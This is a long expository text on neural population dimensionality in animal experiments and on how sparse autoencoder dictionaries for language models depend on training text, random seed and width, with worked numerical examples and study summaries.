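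Even without a task, the mice ran, sniffed and moved their whiskers, and 16 dimensions of facial movement, measured from video, predicted about 31% of the reliable variance. Someone who attributes low counts to simple tasks can therefore argue that the mice were doing something far more varied than reaching for eight targets. That argument accounts for only part of the activity. The rest might reflect movements that the camera did not capture or internal states such as motivation, or the circuit might generate it by itself.

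When images did appear, the ongoing activity continued, and the responses were added in almost entirely separate directions. In the rats' gustatory cortex, by contrast, a taste reduced the dimensionality. The brain areas and time scales differ, but the participation ratio could also fall without any loss of ongoing activity if the response added one strong new direction, as in the earlier mixture of legal documents and recipes. A lower participation ratio after a stimulus can therefore mean that some patterns stopped, as in the clustered model, or that a strong response outweighed them. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to measure the variance that remains in the original directions.

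### Patterns that monkeys could not learn to produce in a day

Perhaps the strongest evidence for a limit in the circuit comes from an experiment that rewarded monkeys for leaving their usual patterns of neural activity. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used a brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity into cursor movement. Two monkeys steered the cursor to one of eight targets using 85 to 91 units in motor cortex, where a unit is the spiking activity recorded by one electrode.

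The computer first represented the activity of all the units as a mixture of ten patterns, each a set of units that tended to vary together. It then converted the strengths of these patterns into the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed. The ten patterns span a flat subspace that the researchers call the intrinsic manifold. They estimated it again each day from a short calibration session.

Once a monkey could steer well, the researchers changed one of the two steps. In a within-manifold change, the ten patterns stayed the same but moved the cursor differently, so the monkey could succeed by producing familiar patterns at different times. In an outside-manifold change, the units contributed differently to the patterns, so the monkey had to make units vary together in unfamiliar combinations. For example, if two neurons share an input and their activity normally rises and falls together,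 a cursor that responds to the difference in their activity is hard to control, because the monkey has to raise the activity of one without the other.

The monkeys practised each new mapping for 400 or 600 trials. They regained good control after within-manifold changes, but mostly stayed impaired after outside-manifold ones. When the original mapping returned after a within-manifold change, they briefly steered badly, a sign that they had adapted to the change. They showed no such after-effect following an outside-manifold change, so they had probably learned little.

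Sadtler and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The two kinds of change made performance equally bad at first, and they required similar changes in the directions that individual units preferred. The angle between the new mapping and the original one was also the same for both kinds of change.

Activity did not leave the ten dimensions within one session, even when the task rewarded patterns outside them. This suggests that a simple task was not the only reason activity stayed there. But the experiment doesn't show that motor cortex has only ten dimensions. The best estimate varied from 4 to 16 between days, and Sadtler and colleagues decline to give a "true" dimensionality, partly because it probably depends on what the animal is doing. They estimated the manifold while the cursor moved to the same eight targets, so a direction that motor cortex uses only for climbing or grasping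 would have counted as outside it.

Steven Chase, one of the researchers, goes further in Nautilus' *Brains Cling to Old Habits When Learning New Tricks*, calling the manifold "something really intrinsic to the brain". The results support a persistent constraint, but they don't show that it lies in the connections within motor cortex. The monkeys would fail in the same way if the inputs from other brain areas could push motor cortex activity in only a few directions. They might also fail because they search for a solution among movements they already know.

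The limit also depends on the time scale of learning. Sadtler and colleagues suggested that several days of practice might help with outside-manifold mappings, perhaps by expanding or turning the manifold. Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex*, summarise two later studies. The first found that short-term learning mainly attached existing patterns to new movements, and the second found that new patterns appeared only after extensive training. The limit seen after a few hundred trials is therefore at least partly a limit on how fast the circuit can change. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* builds such slow change into a model, and predicts that recovery from outside-manifold changes will be worse if the interface does not keep updating its estimate of the manifold. It proposes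 testing this by holding that estimate fixed while the rest of the interface adapts.

### The same images before and after learning

Learning can also change the directions a neural population uses while the stimuli stay the same. Bartolo and colleagues recorded between 585 and 1,026 neurons at a time in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Each block of 80 trials introduced two images the monkey had never seen, and the monkey chose between them by looking left or right. In "What" blocks, one image earned a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, wherever they appeared. In "Where" blocks, the chance of reward depended on the direction of the eye movement, regardless of the image. Between trials 30 and 50, the better and worse options swapped without warning.

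The researchers averaged the activity for each choice, before and after the swap, in two quarter-second windows. Over 24 blocks this gave 192 patterns. Capturing 80% of their variance took 25 dimensions, and capturing 90% took 52. The count rose as they added blocks, faster for What blocks than for Where blocks. For only the difference between the two choices in each block, What blocks needed 20 dimensions and Where blocks needed 14, out of a possible 48 each.

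This comparison is weaker evidence for learning than it appears. The images were new in every block of both types, so the count didn't grow on a fixed set of stimuli. Noise in the block averages also adds a little to the count with each added block, though this should affect both types about equally. When Bartolo and colleagues removed the first principal component from each condition, the difference between What and Where blocks was no longer statistically significant.

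The swap in the middle of each block gives a better test, because the images and eye movements stay the same and only the rewards change. In What blocks, the direction in activity space that separated the two choices before the swap separated them less well afterwards. The neurons now represented the same choices partly along other directions, so activity from the two phases together spanned more dimensions than activity from either phase alone. The effect was smaller in Where blocks. Activity for the two choices moved closer together along the old direction, but a classifier could still tell them apart about as well as before the swap.

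The first trials of a block support the same conclusion. When a monkey first chose between two new images, its prefrontal activity did not yet differ between them along the directions that later distinguished them. The difference emerged as the monkey learned what each image was worth. A list of the images and eye movements would therefore not fully describe what the activity reflects, just as the physical force did not in the experiment by Amematsro and colleagues with an inverted display.

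The claim that the task sets the limit can be tested only if the task parameters are fixed before the dimensions are counted. Otherwise, any extra dimension could be explained afterwards by adding another parameter. Adding the reward rule is reasonable here because the experimenters controlled it, and the task would then account for the dimension count again.

The three regimes defined by Gao and colleagues don't settle the question either. Twenty-five dimensions is far below both 192 patterns and 585 neurons, which looks circuit-limited. But 25 is the number of dimensions needed to reach 80% of the variance, not a participation ratio, and the 192 patterns were not equally distinct. Half came from a time window right after the window for the other half, and all contained strong activity common to every trial.

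### Making the task harder for the same neurons

A more direct test is to give the same neurons increasingly complex tasks and measure the dimensionality of their activity. If the task sets the limit, dimensionality should rise roughly as much as the NTC does. If the circuit sets it, dimensionality should level off while the NTC keeps rising, and activity in the new conditions should stay in directions that the neurons already used. Gao and colleagues could only do the reverse with their reaching data, making the task simpler by discarding parts of it.

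Adding conditions is not enough to make a task more complex. In *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex*, one monkey reached to 120 targets and another to 132, compared with eight targets in the recordings that Gao and colleagues used. Just before the signal to move, six principal components held 95% of the variance between targets in the first monkey, and five did in the second. The variances in the paper imply participation ratios of about 2.5 and 1.5. These low ratios are not evidence of a circuit limit, even though by this measure there were about 50 times as many targets as dimensions in the first monkey and nearly 90 times as many in the second. All the targets lay on one flat surface, many of them a centimetre from the next, and the activity changed smoothly across it. Filling in the gaps between such targets hardly raises the NTC.

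When researchers have varied the conditions more widely, the count has usually risen, as it did in V1 with different movies and in prefrontal cortex as Bartolo and colleagues added blocks. They think the prefrontal count might level off, because a memory network of a given size can store only a limited number of patterns. They used about two dozen blocks, which is little compared with what a monkey learns in its life, so the ceiling, if it exists, could be much higher than any count they measured.

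Perich reports that motor cortex activity appears higher-dimensional across a broad set of behaviours than during point-to-point reaching, and he expects dimension counts in general to be higher than those from early experiments on constrained tasks. He also thinks that a circuit's recurrent connections limit the states it can reach. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* cites evidence that the same manifold might serve several wrist and reach-to-grasp movements. These observations are compatible if similar movements share dimensions and very different movements add new ones. To tell whether a shared manifold reflects a circuit limit, one would need to know how many dimensions the NTC allows for the combined set of movements.

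The largest recordings don't necessarily show whether the limit is in the circuit or in the task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* covers 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas, recorded in 139 mice by 12 laboratories, but all the mice performed the same decision-making task. The data are very useful for comparing areas, but they can't show what happens in one area when the task becomes more complex. In recordings of spontaneous behaviour, the activity is varied, but the experimenter doesn't control how varied it is.

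If dimensionality rises after a monkey spends weeks mastering a harder task, the training may have changed the circuit. A better test would mix several behaviours that the animal already knows within one session, while recording the same neurons. If three such behaviours had eight dimensions each, a combined count near 24 would mean that they use separate directions and that the circuit's limit is higher still. A combined count near eight would be evidence of a circuit limit, provided that the NTC of the combined behaviours was much larger than eight and enough neurons were recorded to detect the difference.

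## Why does a sparse dictionary's content depend on the text it is trained on?

The text used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) limits which directions can appear in the language model's activations, just as the stimuli in an experiment limit which directions of activity can appear in a recording. The text also affects which features get their own latent. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so only some of the features that occur in the text may get one, depending largely on how often each feature occurs.

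### How much a latent lowers the loss

Training makes an SAE's loss small on average over all the training tokens. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as an allocation problem: given N latents, which features should get them? They assume that features have perpendicular directions and that each latent responds to only one feature. The average loss is then a sum with one term per feature:

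average loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the remaining loss on those tokens.

In the simplest case, a feature is either absent or present at strength 1. When a feature without a latent is present, the reconstruction omits it, giving a squared error of 1. With a latent, only the sparsity penalty α remains. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − α), where pᵢ is the feature's frequency. Since 1 − α is the same for every feature, the loss is lowest when the N most frequent features each have one latent and the rest have none.

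If features differ in strength, a latent for a feature of strength m lowers the loss by pᵢ(m² − αm), so a strong feature can get a latent even if it is rare. When the penalty is small, a latent for a feature of strength 3 that occurs once in 90,000 tokens lowers the loss about as much as a latent for a feature of strength 1 that occurs once in 10,000. The formula has no term for how much a feature affects the model's output.

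### One model, two training texts

Suppose a model has one million features of equal strength, and the i-th most common one occurs on a fraction 0.1/i of tokens. An SAE with 10,000 latents would then cover the 10,000 most common features, down to those that occur once in 100,000 tokens. Suppose also that 1,000 of these features concern chemistry, with ranks 1,000, 2,000, and so on up to 1,000,000. Only ten of them are among the 10,000 most common, so the dictionary would have ten chemistry latents.

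Researchers then train a second SAE of the same width on the same model, using text in which chemistry features are 100 times as frequent. The chemistry feature at rank 500,000 now occurs as often as an ordinary feature at rank 5,000, so it gets a latent. If the new cutoff is at ordinary rank R, the dictionary covers about R ordinary features plus the R/10 chemistry features with old ranks up to 100R. The total, 1.1R, must equal 10,000, so R is about 9,100.

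| | Original text | Text with more chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry features with a latent | 10 | about 910 |
| Other features with a latent | 9,990 | about 9,090 |
| Rarest feature with a latent | once in 100,000 tokens | once in 91,000 tokens |

Chemistry features make up only about 5% of all feature occurrences in the second text, up from 0.05% in the original. Yet someone who compared just the dictionaries might conclude that the second SAE came from a model with ninety times as many chemistry features. An SAE trained on the original text would need about 910,000 latents to cover 910 chemistry features.

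The example assumes that all features are equally strong, that each gets at most one latent, and that training finds the best allocation. If chemistry features were weaker than average, fewer would get a latent. If several latents went to one common feature, fewer would remain for the rare ones.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a related result without assuming perpendicular directions or perfect training. It shows that wider SAEs recover more of the features that are most frequent in their training data, provided the number of active latents is suitable. The theorem guarantees that an SAE finds a feature if its frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all features that rank beyond the SAE's width.

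This condition is hard to meet. In the example, the 990,000 features beyond the cutoff together occur 0.46 times per token, while the most common feature occurs on only one token in ten, so the theorem would not guarantee the recovery of any feature. In simulations, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that SAEs recover far more features than the theorem guarantees, so it supports the general pattern better than any particular count.

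### Which concepts had a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet?

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested the role of frequency on a full-sized model. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. To see whether an SAE had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

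Even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list all the boroughs and name streets in many of them.

The researchers then examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements nearly always had a latent, while those with few or no mentions did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working latents (those that fired at least once on a test sample). The largest SAE had about 12 million working latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require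 a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that this pattern may come from Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. If the frequencies are c/i, as in the worked example, the rarest feature with a latent in a dictionary of N latents has a frequency of c/N, so ten times as many latents lower this threshold tenfold. If the frequencies fell as 1/i^1.5, the threshold would drop about 32-fold. The measured curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided after the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of working latents, which fits Zipf's law better than the steeper decline.

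These curves rise gradually, whereas the example has a sharp cutoff. Differences in strength between features could explain the gradual rise, as could errors in counting mentions. For example, a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

A larger problem is that the SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's own. A rare element might lack a latent because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training text, or because it seldom appeared in Claude's and Claude never formed a feature for it. The boroughs show that a dictionary can lack a latent for something within the model's knowledge, but they don't show that each borough has its own feature. As Templeton and colleagues point out, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the SAE's training text while keeping the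 model the same.

### Features that may be too rare to find

Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that current dictionaries may be unable to capture most features. An SAE with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. He compares them to dark matter, in the original sense of matter that astronomers could not observe.

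The argument assumes that Claude needs a separate feature for each coffee shop it knows about. If Claude instead represents a shop by combining features for coffee, the neighbourhood and a few words of the name, far fewer features could be missing. Olah presents the note as a developing idea and its estimate as a rough inference.

Finding such features would also take a lot of text. Templeton and colleagues reason that if each feature must appear a fixed number of times in the training text for an SAE to learn it, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of features. For instance, if a feature must appear 1,000 times, one that occurs once in a billion tokens takes a trillion tokens to learn. Olah says much more efficient methods might change this, but he is very uncertain whether they exist.

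An SAE may reconstruct activations poorly because it lacks rare features or because the activations have a structure that no SAE can represent well. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. Either cause could explain this, because text with many very rare features would also be hard to reconstruct at every width tried so far.

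### When a latent mixes two features

A feature without its own latent can still affect the dictionary. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial activations with two features, A and B. B occurred only with A, on a fifth of the tokens that contained A. The latent pointed mainly in A's direction, with a component about a quarter as large in B's direction. The B component adds a little error when A occurs alone and removes more when both occur. When A and B were less likely to occur together than separately, the latent had a negative component of B. When they were independent, the latent matched A.

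Which features occur together depends on the text. Two features that are independent in general text might nearly always coincide in medical records, so a narrow SAE trained on those records could mix them.

To measure such mixing in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should move along the new latent's direction by more than chance. Old latents did move this way, so adding latents changes what the existing ones represent. The effect was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536.

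### Features that form continuous families

The rule of one latent per feature can also fail when a feature varies continuously, as the time of day does. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that each latent fired on one arc. Adding latents, up to dozens of them, kept shortening the arcs and slightly lowering the loss. An SAE could therefore devote many latents to one common continuous feature and leave rarer features without any.

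How serious this is depends on two rates. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and the loss on each feature falls as n^(−b) when it gets n latents. If b is larger than a, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width N. If a is larger, it grows only as

N^((1+b)/(1+a))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, using ten times as many latents would increase the number of features found only fivefold. Even one continuous feature can have a large effect if it is common enough. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

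Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. When the points in their artificial data also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in intensity, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic. Latents that divide up one family should also point in nearly the same direction, but the Gemma 2 SAEs the researchers examined had few latents that close together.

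Their estimate of a is harder to interpret. They ranked the latents in two Gemma SAEs by how often they fired, and the rates fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They took this to mean that a is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + a, so a would be negative, and rare features would not be at a disadvantage. Even the corrected value isn't decisive, because latents that share a continuous family fire at similar rates, which would make the decline look slower.

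### Why width is not a count

A wider dictionary can lower the loss by finding new features, but also by dividing up what a narrower one already covered, which researchers call feature splitting. This makes it hard to count a model's features by widening the dictionary until it stops finding anything new. A latent for San Francisco in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

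The sparsity penalty helps explain why a sparse dictionary's content depends on its training text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active for each. Nine latents, one for each combination, can do the same with only one active at a time. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the two dictionaries would have 200 and 10,000 latents.

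For perpendicular features of strength 1, separate latents for "blue" and "square" incur a total penalty of 2α. A single "blue square" latent produces the same activation at a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41α. With α = 0.1, the combined latent lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time a blue square occurs, while a latent for a feature that lacked one lowers it by 0.9 each time that feature occurs. An extra latent is therefore better used for "blue square" only if blue squares are at least 15 times as frequent as the most common missing feature. So the training text also influences which combinations a wide dictionary contains.

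Leask and colleagues tested how much of a larger dictionary is new by taking latents from wider SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small and adding them one at a time to narrower SAEs. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which showed that they contributed something the narrower dictionary lacked, while others made it worse because they duplicated existing content. Some latents from wide SAEs could also be broken down into simpler parts. For example, a latent for Einstein was roughly a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* cites a finding that after a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of its latents represent new concepts.

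Peng, Kleinberg and Garg got more favourable results when they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had close matches in every larger SAE. The larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus many more specific ones.

These findings are compatible because one is about the larger dictionary and the other is about the smaller. Suppose a dictionary grows from 10,000 to 20,000 latents, a third of the larger dictionary's latents are novel, and 70% of the old latents survive. The larger dictionary then has about 6,700 novel latents, 7,000 old ones, and 6,300 that cover the smaller dictionary's content in a different way. The number of concepts therefore rises by about two thirds when the number of latents doubles.

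The required sparsity also affects how much splitting occurs. In one of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's tests, a latent for words that start with "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew, then recovered at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when they let the narrower SAEs use more latents at once. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* argues that an SAE has to split a feature to reconstruct it accurately if the feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active together. For points on a circle, an SAE with one active latent at a time would need 32 directions to keep the squared error below 1% everywhere, but if two can be active together, it can reproduce the circle exactly with four.

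Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows mathematically that, under a sparsity penalty, the best dictionary never has a latent that fires only when another latent is also firing. It therefore can't contain one latent for all base64 text and another for base64 digits, even if the model represents both. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found broad and specific latents together, such as "music", "jazz" and "John Coltrane", but their SAEs limited the number of active latents without penalizing how strongly those latents fired, so Dorrell's result doesn't directly apply. Whether a dictionary has latents for both a category and its members may thus depend on the training method.

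Dorrell also shows that, as a dictionary gets wider, its categories become finer until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. At that limit, the number of latents reflects how varied the sample is. The conditions for an optimal dictionary also depend on the text. The SAEs that Dorrell tested met these conditions on their training data, but increasingly failed to meet them as the data became less similar to the training data.

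Dictionary width still affects the feature count when only latents that match known concepts are counted. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations (2026)* compared SAE latents with labelled properties of images and found that scores rose with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs. A larger dictionary has more chances of an accidental match. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also describe SAEs that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. A concept-matching score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of an untrained dictionary of the same width.

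### How training text compares with a task

An SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training text, so the text sets an upper limit, as neural task complexity (NTC) does. The parallel is closest for the very wide dictionaries that Dorrell describes, which have one latent for each direction in the data, much as the NTC for separate stimuli equals the number of stimuli.

But a participation ratio can't exceed the number of units, while an SAE for a layer of 4,096 units can have millions of latents. Width and sparsity, which researchers choose, also affect a feature count but don't appear in the formula for the NTC. Sampling the same reach more finely doesn't raise the NTC, whereas more text of the same kind keeps adding rare features that a wide enough SAE could learn.

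Rare features hardly change the participation ratio, but each one that has a latent adds as much to a dictionary's feature count as a common feature does. Suppose the million features in the worked example occur independently and have random directions in a layer of 4,096 units. Making chemistry 100 times as common would raise the participation ratio only from about 138 to 151. The dictionary would still have 10,000 latents, but the number about chemistry would rise from ten to 910.

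## How much do dictionaries trained on different text differ?

In the worked example with a million features, changing the text raised the number of chemistry latents from ten to about 910 while the model stayed the same. Comparisons on real models are harder to interpret because nobody has a list of a model's features to check a dictionary against. Researchers can compare how well two dictionaries reconstruct the same text, or match latents between them and count the close pairs. Dictionaries that reconstruct text almost equally well may have few latents in common, so the two methods can lead to very different conclusions.

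### Web text and chat logs in one small model

In 2024, researchers trained two SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small language model tuned for conversation. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained with the same settings on 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, which the researchers treated as web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. A chat model's input has special markers around each message. The researchers added these to the web text so that the web SAE could also learn how the model represents them.

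They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text. The table gives the share of variance that the reconstruction explained, with the average number of active latents per token in brackets:

| | Tested on web text | Tested on chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on web text | 80.8% (63) | 75.4% (75) |
| SAE trained on chat logs | 74.2% (71) | 81.2% (57) |

On chat logs, the web SAE left about 30% more variance unexplained than the chat SAE, despite using more latents per token. On web text, the chat SAE was worse by a similar margin. A lucky training run can't easily explain this, because an SAE that was better overall would probably have done better on both kinds of text.

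The researchers also replaced the language model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. On chat logs, the web SAE worsened prediction about 1.3 times as much as the chat SAE did, while on web text the chat SAE worsened it 2.2 times as much as the web SAE did. The chat SAE was therefore at a greater disadvantage on text unlike its training data, perhaps because web text covers more subjects than conversations with chatbots do.

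Explained variance is an average over all tokens, so it reveals little about any particular feature. The researchers therefore also tested a direction that earlier work had tied to refusals, which is the difference between the model's average activation after harmful requests and its average activation after harmless ones. They ranked each SAE's latents by how differently they fired on the two sets of requests, took the top-ranked ones, and found the weighted sum of their directions closest to the refusal direction. It took more than 32 latents from the web SAE to get closer than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

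The kind of text seemed to matter more than the amount. Even an SAE trained only on the users' messages, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web SAE, which was trained on 400 million. The researchers' explanation is that requests a chatbot would refuse are rare on the web, so using a latent for them would do little to improve a dictionary of this size.

Chat logs might also have had an advantage because the activations came from a chat model. To check this, the researchers trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before its conversational tuning. The SAE trained on the base model's activations from chat logs reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model's activations from web text. For this direction, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

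The researchers point out that they used one small model and trained a single SAE on each dataset. They also chose a direction that should favour the SAE trained on chat logs, and a direction tied to legal citations might well have given the opposite result. Because they did not match the latents of the two dictionaries, the experiment shows that the dictionaries differ in what they can express, but not how many of the 32,768 latents changed.

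### Pulling a dictionary towards one subject

Changing only part of the training text can change which latents an SAE learns. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that adding more text about one topic to the training mix gave an SAE more latents about that topic.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried to do the same for rare concepts without collecting new text. They started with an SAE for the language model Gemma-2b. The SAE had 16,384 latents and had been trained on OpenWebText, a general web corpus. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to search OpenWebText for similar passages, kept 13.9 million tokens, and trained the SAE a little further on them. For comparison, they also trained the original SAE further on all of OpenWebText.

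Both SAEs had the same starting point, so comparing them isolates the effect of the text better than comparing two SAEs trained from scratch would. The extra training was also short: 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 4 million tokens, a hundredth of what each of the Qwen SAEs used.

On physics papers, Gemma predicted text better with the specialised SAE's reconstructions than with the general one's, at the same number of active latents and averaged over three training seeds. How the researchers chose the passages mattered too. Searching by keyword worked reasonably well on physics papers but much less well on physics questions and answers, which suggests that the SAE had partly learned the style of the papers. Searching by meaning, using embeddings, worked better on both.

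To find out what the new latents represented, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent's direction most promotes, then measured what share of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. For rare tokens, the share was clearly higher with the specialised SAE, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. They found a similar effect with toxic language. This is indirect evidence for new features, since a latent can have a technical term among its top ten tokens without representing that term. But it does show a change in content that an average over general text would probably have missed.

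They also changed the dictionary's content without changing the text. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss, which favours common features, with

(1/t) × log(average of e^(tL))

where L is the loss on one token and t is a positive number. A token now influences training in proportion to e^(tL). With t = 1, a token with a loss of 3 has about 7.4 times the influence of a token with a loss of 1, so badly reconstructed tokens get more attention. According to Muhamed and colleagues, this covers more rare concepts but gives less precise control over individual ones. So even a rare feature's absence from a dictionary reflects the training objective as well as the text.

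### Dictionaries differ even when the text does not

An SAE's weights start from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different latents even when the training text is the same. If a web dictionary and a chat dictionary shared 40% of their latents, the difference in text might therefore not account for all of the other 60%. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this effect by training SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights.

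The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so the 500th latent in one dictionary need not correspond to the 500th in another. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs every latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder's vectors, which determine when a latent fires, and once for the decoder's, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

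Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens for Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared about 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then compared nine seeds for Pythia and found that about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent independently had the same 42% chance of appearing in each other dictionary, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore recur in nearly every run and others in hardly any. Those that recur tend to fire more often, although some that fire often were unique to one run.

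A latent that appears in only one dictionary can still look meaningful. In one of two SAEs trained on the same corpus, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The closest latent in the other SAE responded to short pieces of text inside longer words, often in other languages. If the second SAE had been trained on different text, someone could easily have concluded that the first corpus contained more law.

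The baseline for comparing dictionaries trained on different corpora is the overlap between two dictionaries trained on the same corpus with different seeds. If web and chat dictionaries share 40% of their features and the two seeds share 42%, changing the text has had almost no measurable effect on the overlap. If the two seeds share 90%, changing the text has cut the overlap by more than half.

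### How large is the seed effect?

Both baselines are realistic. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training. It also depended on the type of SAE. Newer SAEs, which keep the K largest activations for each token, are more sensitive to the seed than the older kind, which penalises the sum of activations. They cite earlier work on GPT-2 that used the older kind with smaller dictionaries, in which more than 90% of latents recurred across seeds.

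Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the effect one latent at a time. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to each latent's. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of them. Latents that reappeared in at least 95% of runs counted as stable, and those that reappeared in at most 5% as unstable:

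| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the 64 largest | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The average of three quarters is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match, and their dictionaries had half as many latents. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a baseline from one study to a comparison of corpora in another.

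The Qwen SAEs were the same type as those in the first row, with similar numbers of active latents and shares of explained variance. Seed variation is therefore a weaker objection to that experiment than the 30% figure for Llama suggests, though the model and dictionary size were different. Seed variation is also less likely to explain the refusal direction result, because three separately trained SAEs, each with some chat text in its training data, reconstructed the direction better than the SAE trained on web text with the chat model. The web SAE could still have been an unusually bad run.

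The text can also change the baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues cite *FaithfulSAE* (2025), which reported that SAEs agree better across seeds when they are trained on text the language model generated. External text may contain material unlike anything the model saw in training. If agreement across seeds differs between corpora, a fair comparison needs a separate baseline for each corpus, with at least two seeds per corpus.

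Both Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, trained SAEs with different seeds on the same tokens in the same order, so their comparisons leave out the effect of sampling different documents. The most suitable baseline for comparing web text with chat logs would be two SAEs with different seeds, trained on separate samples of web text.

### More text and different samples from one corpus

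Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much the size of the sample can matter within a single corpus. They used one source of web text, FineWeb, and for each model compared an SAE trained on 500 million activations with SAEs trained on random subsets of 1%, 5% and 10%. For Gemma-2-2B, the shares of latents that matched the largest run, by the same definition as in Paulo and Belrose, were:

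| Activations used | Penalty on activations | Keeps the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

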